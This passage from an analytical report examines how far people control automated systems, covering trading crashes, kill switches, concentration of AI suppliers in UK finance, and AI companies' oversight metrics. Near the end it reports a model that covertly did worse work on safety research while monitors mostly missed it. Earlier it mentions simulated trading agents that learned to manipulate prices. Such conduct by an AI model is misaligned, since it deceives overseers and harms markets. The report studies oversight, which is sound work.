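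The European Securities and Markets Authority produced both European figures from the same trades. It got 24% by counting only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading. It got 43% by counting any firm whose fastest tenth of order changes and cancellations took less than a tenth of a second, which includes investment banks' trading desks. The shares rise to 58% and 76% when measured by number of orders instead of value traded, because fast traders cancel most of their orders.

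All of these figures are at least six years old, so they are a poor guide to trading in 2026. Regulators could produce better ones, because EU rules have required firms since January 2018 to report which person or algorithm made each investment decision and which one carried it out. That distinction matters for control. A pension fund that decides to buy £50 million of shares and lets software spread the purchase over a day has delegated very little, but the purchase counts as algorithmic trading just as much as if software had also picked the shares.

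### Losing control in minutes

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to a joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, the crash began when a fund manager used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

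High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The algorithm finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same fund manager had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size, using a mix of manual and automated trading that took account of price and time.

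No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The selling algorithm followed its instructions, and nobody has shown that the programs trading with it did otherwise. The regulators' account was also incomplete. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose fake orders had added to the pressure on prices that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Investigators can use detailed records to explain a crash, but in this case the full explanation took years.

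The fall in futures stopped when software at the Chicago exchange applied a rule that paused trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. The price then began to recover. No official could have understood what was happening and ordered that pause in time. The recovery came too late for many individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

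Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had no such pause when its software failed on 1 August 2012, and it lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, a setting meant for the new code activated an obsolete program on that server. The program kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

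Knight's staff could see the unwanted shares accumulating but didn't know why. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the obsolete program there too. The company's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before trading began, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

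Knight lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, the firm would have lost around $50 million even if a team had found the fault in five minutes, which is fast by most standards. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average pace those positions grew, a working limit would have stopped the program in less than a second.

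### Limits in place of review

After the Flash Crash, American regulators and exchanges tightened three kinds of control. Pre-trade limits block an order before it leaves the firm if, for example, it is too large or priced too far from the last trade. Kill switches cancel a firm's outstanding orders and block new ones. Trading halts stop all trading in a particular share or across the whole market.

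The SEC has required brokers to apply pre-trade limits since July 2011. Knight failed a year later, and the SEC fined it $12 million, the first penalty under this rule. Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades outside a price band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% can stop it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

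Under this system, almost every algorithmic order takes effect without anyone examining it, so the unreviewed share, measured as it was for the benefits office, is close to 100%. People set the maximum order size, the width of the band and the length of a pause, and the software applies those settings to every order, including orders that arrive a millisecond apart.

Some of these controls have now been tested in real conditions. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and trading resumed each time. The controls for individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds that held shares that were not trading, and some funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth. The designers had not planned for hundreds of overlapping pauses, which cause problems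 that pausing a single share does not.

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London office who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators, who fined the bank about £62 million, its controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount. The algorithm's slow pace gave the trader time to intervene, so limits on speed, as well as limits on size, can protect human control.

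A firm can measure its limits much as an office measures its reviewers, by sending faulty orders into a copy of the trading system and recording how much gets through. The expected damage from a fault is roughly

$$\text{loss before stopping} = \text{loss per minute} \times \text{minutes until trading stops}$$

The general test for reversal time can be applied to money. If a firm could survive a $100 million loss and a fault might cost $10 million a minute, the firm has ten minutes to stop it. When staff need 45 minutes, as Knight's did, only an automatic limit can protect the firm. The calculation should use the fastest rate of loss the software could plausibly cause, because an average from quiet trading would overstate how long staff have.

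### AI agents in British finance

Most trading algorithms follow fixed instructions or fairly narrow statistical models. AI agents can plan a series of actions themselves, so it is harder to know in advance which limits they need. The best current data on how far financial firms have adopted AI agents comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms.

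DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the 196 firms that responded to its survey completed the full version, which included questions about agents. Of these 105 firms, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval only for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers.

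The 2026 figure of 2% for full autonomy is not directly comparable with the 2% in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), because the 2026 figure is a share of firms and the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses. A firm with 200 ordinary AI systems and one autonomous agent would count fully towards the 2026 figure but hardly at all towards the 2024 one.

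Another figure from 2024 has an unclear base. The survey found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous", meaning that the software made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Read literally, this is 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all AI uses. The Bank of England may instead have meant 24% of all uses, which is almost twice as many, or 24% of firms, as the label on the accompanying chart suggests. Anyone who quotes the 24% should say which base they are assuming.

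Like the public registers of AI, the two surveys don't count decisions. They also rely on what firms report about themselves. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% to 86%, but the regulators warn against comparing the two figures directly because the mix of firms and the scope of the survey changed.

Surveys outside Britain suggest wider experimentation, but have the same problems of definition. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 financial institutions, technology suppliers and public authorities across 151 jurisdictions. According to Banking Exchange, a trade publication, it found that 52% of finance firms were already "using" agentic AI. The law firm Burges Salmon describes over half of firms as "experimenting" with agents, and about 21% as having moved beyond the pilot stage. The 21% figure is the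 better guide to dependence, since a firm can usually abandon a pilot without disrupting its customers, though it doesn't show what the agents have permission to do.

Large trading firms seem cautious about letting AI decide on trades. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI do this by itself. A firm can have this policy and still execute most of its trades by algorithm, because a person or an older kind of model may have chosen what to buy.

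Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that it would probably be unrealistic to depend on people to supervise everything AI agents do. She suggested that markets might need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. By September the Bank's governor was calling for a kill switch too, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

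A kill switch for AI would be harder to use than one that cancels trading orders. Even after a firm cancels a trading program's orders, someone has to decide whether to keep or sell what the firm already holds. If an agent also manages the firm's cash and its customers' payments, switching it off could stop those too, so the firm would also need another way to handle them.

### Measuring dependence on suppliers

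British financial firms increasingly buy their AI instead of building it. Third parties supplied 17% of reported AI systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) shows a higher share among systems that firms rated as having a high impact on their business, where it rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

Part of this rise may come from a change in what firms reported. High-impact systems fell from 16% of the total to about 7%, although their number increased. Together these figures imply that the number of high-impact systems from outside suppliers grew by more than half. But about two-thirds more firms answered the survey (196, up from 118), so the average firm may have no more of these systems than before. The regulators could check this by comparing only the firms that answered both surveys.

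Firms also know less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had bought, compared with 77% for those they had built. For bought systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In a 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. That question covered bought and built systems together, so the two surveys can't show whether understanding has improved.

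A contract can entitle a bank to compensation if a model fails, but it doesn't help the bank's staff notice when the model starts to fail. A more useful measure of control would be whether a firm can test a supplier's update before it takes effect, refuse it, and keep running the old version. A bank that can do all three has a good deal of control over software it doesn't understand in depth.

Another risk is that many firms depend on the same few suppliers. The simplest measure is the share held by the largest three. In 2024 the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers (up from 18% two years earlier) and 33% of the data providers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships.

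A top-three share doesn't show how the three compare with each other. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index does, by squaring each supplier's share and adding the results:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of supplier $i$. The index is 1 if there is one supplier and 0.1 if there are ten of equal size. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. Suppose there are ten cloud suppliers, of which the largest three together have 79% and the other seven have 3% each.

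| Shares of the largest three | Top-three share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.3%, 26.3%, 26.3% | 79% | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| 59%, 10%, 10% | 79% | 0.37 | 2.7 |

The top-three share is the same in both cases, but in the second, a failure at one company would affect well over half the market.

The result also depends on which layer of suppliers the index covers. Suppose ten banks buy fraud detection from ten different companies. The index for those companies is 0.1, which looks safe. But if eight of them use the same underlying AI model and the other two each use a different one, the index for models is 0.66. A bank that adds a second fraud-detection company to reduce its risk might end up using the same model twice.

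A supplier's share of relationships also counts a bank that rents a server for experiments as much as one that runs its payments on the same cloud. Weighting each relationship by the transactions that would stop in an outage would correct for this. Regulators would still need to know how long each bank would take to switch suppliers, because a supplier with 5% of the market could be more dangerous than one with 40% if nobody else offers what it does.

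Concentration can still be the better choice. Suppose 100 banks each use a small supplier that fails five days a year, at different times. On a typical day, one or two banks are down. If all 100 move to a large supplier that fails only one day a year, total disruption falls from 500 bank-days to 100. Each bank becomes more reliable, but the system as a whole becomes more fragile, because all the banks go down on the same day and customers can't turn to another one.

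Britain has begun to regulate some of these suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators were due in July 2026 to start overseeing the resilience of the services these companies provide to the financial sector. All four sell cloud services, and none mainly develops AI models. The banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

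Other authorities have less data. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI. For suppliers, these cover how critical a service is, how easily a firm could replace it, and how concentrated the market is. The FSB found that most monitoring was at an early stage, partly because authorities lacked data and had no common definitions of AI or its uses. Without common definitions, regulators can't combine figures from different countries, even though banks in those countries may depend on the same company. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

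### When many models sell at once

Firms that share a supplier won't necessarily behave alike. Two funds could give the same model different data and goals, and reach opposite conclusions. Funds with different models could also make the same trades because the models were trained on the same price history. Supplier concentration is therefore only a rough sign of correlated behaviour, which regulators have to measure separately.

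Correlation between models can make simultaneous selling much more frequent. Suppose each of ten funds uses a model that orders a big sale on one trading day in 20. If the models are independent, at least five funds will sell on the same day about once every 60 years. If all ten use identical models with the same inputs, all ten will sell together about once a month. The average amount of selling is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who looked only at averages, or at one fund at a time, would see no difference.

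Between these extremes, the variance in the number of funds selling on a given day is

$$n p (1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

where $n$ is the number of funds, $p$ is the chance that each one sells, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between pairs. With ten funds, a correlation of only 0.2 makes the variance 2.8 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Measuring $\rho$ in ordinary markets may give false comfort, because models that disagree on quiet days may all react to a crisis in the same way.

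Limits at each firm don't solve this. Suppose 50 funds each have a limit of £200 million in sales an hour, and the market can absorb £2 billion an hour without a sharp fall. If 30 of them sell up to the limit, the total will be £6 billion in an hour, three times what the market can absorb, even though every fund has complied. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly warned in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended.

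Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading algorithms based on neural networks could make markets highly correlated and less resilient, and might even learn to profit from amplifying a shock (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall also sees a risk of collusion between agents. Simulations offer some support for this. In a Wharton School study described by 凤凰网, AI trading programs that never communicated learned to manipulate prices by repeatedly responding to one another.

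Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is now running simulations too, having rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In Project Logos, the Bank and its international partners have AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market to find out which design features lead to herding, meaning that the agents copy each other or react in the same way. Researchers can repeat the same crisis many times in a simulation with one feature changed, which they can't do in a real market. But the results may depend on the models chosen, and a firm's own agents will have instructions and data that the researchers don't have.

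### Whether people kept control of markets

A pessimist can read this history as a loss of control. Nobody can examine orders as fast as they arrive, and in the Flash Crash and at Knight, the people nominally in charge could only watch or make things worse. Nor can any one firm slow down enough for its staff to follow, because faster competitors would get the better prices.

Alternatively, people may have moved their control to a different level. They no longer approve orders, but they decide how much a program can trade and when a market must stop. The five-second pause in Chicago achieved what officials with authority over every order could not have. This explanation, which resembles the argument about the shepherd and the dog, seems the stronger one for conventional trading algorithms. Regulators learned from failures and changed the rules, and markets followed them. Knight had authority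 and a limit on paper but lacked a connection between them, which is an ordinary engineering fault.

But the argument holds only if people can anticipate what needs a limit. They have had decades to learn how trading programs fail, mostly through failures that were expensive but survivable. They have much less experience of AI agents that can change their strategy, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and groups of them. Because few firms let agents trade, losses have been limited so far, but nobody has seen how such agents behave in a real crisis.

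Records of faults, including the near misses that firms now have little reason to publish, could help decide between the two readings. For each fault, a regulator would need to know how much the firm stood to lose, what stopped the fault, and how much the firm had lost by then. Suppose trading firms report 100 faults a year, and limits stop 95 of them before the loss exceeds the amount the firm had planned for. If that number holds steady as agents take over more trading, people are keeping control through design. If it falls to 70, and the other 30 end only when an employee happens to notice or the firm runs out of money, the limits no longer give people control.

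Regulators would also need to test the market as a whole, because each firm's records could look excellent until the day all the firms sold at once. They could ask firms to run their agents through the same simulated crisis and submit the resulting orders. Regulators could then combine the orders to see whether existing trading halts would stop the fall in prices. Before each test, the officials who set the halts should write down what they expect to happen. If their predictions are often badly wrong, they have the authority to limit the market but don't know what their limits will do.

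## What AI companies' own records show

Financial regulators lack many of the fault records they would need to judge who controls a market, but AI companies already hold similar records about their own work. These companies have handed most of their programming and a growing part of their research to AI agents. An agent works by reading text and issuing commands, so the company can log every step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that these logs make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which few employees would accept.

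AI companies can also check their work sooner than most institutions can. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, whereas a benefits officer may not learn that a refusal was wrong until an appeal months later. Good supervision at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that a benefits office could do as well.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much of this the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much people could provide with their expertise, time and tools, and oversight achieved is how much they do provide. The oversight gap is demand minus achievement. Adding capacity to the formula splits the gap into two parts:

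$$D - A = (D - C) + (C - A)$$

Here $D$ is demand, $C$ is capacity and $A$ is the oversight achieved. Suppose a company's agents write 300 code changes a day that somebody ought to check. The engineers could check 200, but they check only 120 because of a deadline. The gap is 180 changes, of which 100 come from a lack of capacity and 80 from capacity that nobody used. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help with those 80 if they faced the same deadline.

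No real company can fill in this formula so precisely. Chan and colleagues avoid saying how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for it. They instead track whether demand for oversight is rising or falling, so their metrics can show that the gap is probably growing but not how large it is.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It may give researchers more time for checking, and better agents may make fewer errors. But agents also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, they said they used its AI model, Claude, most often to fix errors and to understand the company's code. An engineer who relies on Claude to learn how a program works may not notice errors in Claude's explanation.

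### Four records that companies could keep

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, of which four bear most directly on control.

A company could record how AI contributed to each high-stakes decision, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. The people who sign off on the decision would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. They would also say how they checked its work. Their answers could reveal agenda control, which permission records don't show. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Even honest answers could understate it, since the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial mostly didn't notice how much an agent had influenced them.

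Software could also track how researchers spend their time, including time spent reviewing AI output. Review hours are hard to interpret without knowing how much work was reviewed. If review time doubles while agents produce eight times as much, each piece of work gets, on average, a quarter of the review time it used to.

A permission list states which actions agents may take and what approval each one needs. A company has to make these choices when it sets up its agents, so compiling the list takes fairly little extra work. The list also changes before the agents act, whereas Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened. However, staff may give a required approval without checking the action, and managers may grant exceptions every day that the list omits.

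The most informative record, and the hardest to keep, is the share of AI-written work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. Chan and colleagues would also record when each defect was found. Suppose a company eventually finds 100 defects in one month's code. Reviewers found 60, tests before release found 25, and 15 appeared after release. The reviewers caught at most 60% of the defects, since there may be others that nobody has found yet.

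Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can mislead, because companies tend to review the riskiest work. Suppose agents write 1,000 routine code changes, 2% of them faulty, and 1,000 risky ones, 20% of them faulty. Staff review only the risky changes and fix half of the faults. Of the reviewed changes, 10% are still faulty, five times the rate among the unreviewed ones, even though review removed 100 faults. To measure the effect of review, the company would have to choose some changes of each kind at random for closer checking.

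### A million actions by AI agents

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed data on how people supervise agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. The calls were mostly from late 2025 and early 2026 and came from customers who had connected their own software to Claude. Anthropic couldn't reliably link an agent's calls into a session, so it had Claude judge each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

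| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human involved in some way | 73% |
| Irreversible action | 0.8% |
| A human involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| A human involved, highly complex tasks | 67% |

The remaining 27%, or about 270,000 calls, had no apparent human involvement. The true number is probably higher, because when Anthropic's staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation may include a person's message only because an agent is moderating it. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

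These percentages don't measure the share of consequential decisions that go unreviewed. "Involved in some way" is a much weaker test than examining an action before it takes effect. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. A coding agent that edits a file 500 times is 500 times as likely to appear as an agent that makes one payment, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

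The drop from 87% to 67% means that the share of calls without a human was two and a half times as high on complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise differently. Complexity is a poor guide to how much harm a task could do, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the most dangerous tasks get less supervision. Deleting a customer database can take a single step, whereas writing a compiler takes thousands and rarely hurts anyone. An institution would learn more by making the same comparison with actions weighted by the harm they could do.

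### Approving what nobody can undo

About 8,000 of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The published totals don't show how many of these involved a human, which could be all or none. If people were absent as often as they were from other actions, about 2,200 irreversible actions had no human involved. The actual number matters more for control than the total of irreversible actions or the total without a human, and Anthropic could calculate it from its existing labels.

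Someone who watches an agent and steps in when something goes wrong can't unsend an email, so irreversible actions need to be checked beforehand. This may be practical because such actions are rare. If an employee's agents take 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, the employee has to approve only eight, which is few enough to think about each one.

This depends on software recognising irreversible actions before the agent takes them. If the software missed 5%, about 400 of the 8,000 in the sample would have gone through unchecked. Judging actions separately can also miss their combined effect. For example, an agent could add customers to a mailing list, edit a message and set a delivery time, and a person could reverse each step until the message goes out.

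A rate of 0.8% per action can also add up to a high risk over a whole task. If the risk were the same for every action, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so a company should calculate the rate for each job separately.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

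Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, left it on throughout about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does between starting on a request and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

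Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and intervenes when it goes wrong. Anthropic argues that people need to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Data from its own staff offer some support for this view. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

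But the same numbers could also mean that people are supervising less. Claude averages about ten actions per turn. Over 20 turns, a beginner who approves each action manually would approve about 200 actions and interrupt once, while an experienced user with automatic approval would approve none manually and interrupt about twice. Those two interruptions might be better supervision than the 200 approvals if the beginner approved everything without looking, but neither count shows whether that happened.

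Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

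Longer turns would also produce more interruptions per turn. Suppose a beginner's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last three. If the beginner interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the beginner would interrupt 3 times per hour of Claude's work and the experienced user 1.8 times. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which would need more human input.

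The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with that many sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who disliked giving Claude so much freedom may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The averages could therefore change with experience even if no user changed their habits.

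Anthropic's figures could also combine two groups of turns. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns run on automatic approval and nobody ever interrupts them, while users interrupt 15% of the other turns. The overall rate would be 9%, as Anthropic found, even though nobody was supervising the automatic sessions. Anthropic could check this by publishing separate interruption rates for sessions with and without automatic approval.

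Even if people do interrupt the automatic sessions, they may not catch the faults that matter. A company could test this by planting faults in a copy of its systems and choosing at random which users must approve every action and which can let the agent run. It could then compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarms. About 390 planted faults in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 50%.

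If users with automatic approval caught at least as many faults, Anthropic's interpretation would be right for those kinds of fault. If they caught fewer, they would be supervising less effectively, even if they interrupted more often. The company should report irreversible actions separately, because a user who notices a fault ten seconds after the agent has acted may still be able to fix a file but not stop a payment.

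### Who plans and who carries out the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

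This division seems healthy for control, since people still mostly set the goals. Experts delegated more than novices, with each request setting off about 12 actions compared with five. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, such as passing tests, and 4% of novices' did. Experts seem to have had more control even though they delegated more, so a count of delegated actions would be a misleading measure of lost control.

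The 70% may overstate people's role in planning. In the February study, Claude's most common reason for stopping was to let the user choose between approaches it had proposed (35% of stops). If the classifier credits those choices to the user, some of the 70% are choices between options Claude proposed. Decisions made during execution can also shape the result, as the steps of the analysis seemed to in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial. Anthropic could score who proposed each option as well as who chose it.

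The division may also change as models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As that figure rises, researchers have less reason to make each choice themselves. The study of sessions also left out work that agents do without a user, where people presumably make a smaller share of the decisions.

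### AI-written code and AI-led research

The most widely quoted sign of automation at AI companies is the share of code that AI writes. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that it would reach 90% within three to six months. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded in an October 2025 blog post that this hadn't happened even at Anthropic, though AI perhaps wrote most of the company's code and some teams had reached 90%. The Next Web put Claude's share at 80% in June 2026, and Anthropic reported a share of over 90% for September in its October securities filing.

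The share of code written by AI doesn't show who controls the code. Code would count as 100% AI-written whether an engineer specified the program in detail and checked every line Claude wrote, or merged 5,000 lines without opening the file.

The amount of code matters more, because it affects how much people can check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cautions that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the newer code is as good and concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagree.

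Whoever is right about that, an engineer who used to check code for an hour a day would need a full eight-hour day to check eight times as much at the same speed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could respond by having AI review the code, checking only samples or letting more of it through. The share of code that AI writes would be the same in each case, so the company also needs to measure defects by level of review.

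In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of who leads its research as well as who writes its code. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and Claude could count as leading it while people supervised. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company released this figure with three measurements of the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes these as how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates computing power.

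A rise that steep in six months would be important even if the exact figure were wrong, but it doesn't show how much control people lost. Claude might lead a project while a researcher checks every result or reads only a summary. METR found that leading AI companies didn't rely on agents to set research agendas or budgets. That is compatible with the 26%, because people can choose the questions and let Claude run the investigations.

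Such ratings also depend on the rater's threshold. If a project counts as led by Claude once Claude does more than half of the work, a rise in its contribution from 45% to 55% on a quarter of the projects would increase the share it led by 25 percentage points. Using a different rating model could also change the share, even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by having one model rate the February and August records together with the dates removed, and by having researchers rate a sample independently.

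### Companies that measure themselves

All of these figures come from a company that has an interest in what they show. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. Companies might also exaggerate it, because a high figure advertises the product to customers and investors. Even if we were sure the figures were biased, it would be hard to know in which direction to correct them.

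METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of employees, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the questions' wording and lack of detail, and noted that people answering such surveys often misjudge AI's effects.

Outside evaluators can help if they see enough of a company's internal information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team saw internal data on unreleased models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice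 as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether its own findings depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and where evidence is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

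An outside evaluator given access by an AI company can still disagree with it publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Letting AI classify the records creates a different problem, because most of the figures in this section are Claude's judgments about Claude. Anthropic's staff checked the method against internal data, but for privacy reasons they can't read the customer records behind the figures. Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, which made supervision look better than it was, and readers couldn't have known this from the 73% alone. Monitoring software can also miss faults. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research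 tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, where they would track figures like these and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Evaluators who receive only finished percentages can do little more than check the arithmetic. To measure how often the staff and the monitors each catch faults, they could draw sessions at random, read them and plant unexpected faults.

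## Reading the indicators together

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether people still control the code. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* likewise objects that many proposed metrics count how much people use AI without distinguishing use that gives people more control from use that takes it away. The objection applies to AI registers, the share of trading done by algorithms, and the unreviewed share.

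Besides seeded-error tests, the forum post suggests interviewing users, testing whether people can predict a system's behaviour, and asking people how much control they think they have.

### Interviews, predictions and self-reports

An interviewer can ask a manager what they wanted from a system, what they got, and what they could have done if they disliked the result. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) similarly used questionnaires to ask decision makers how they can affect their institutions and how others can influence them, partly to help design indicators of control.

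People in interviews can only report influence they have noticed, and the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial mostly didn't notice the AI agent's. Interviewers can partly avoid this problem by asking about events that records can confirm. "When did you last make the system do something different, and how long did it take?" is a better question than "Do you feel in control?"

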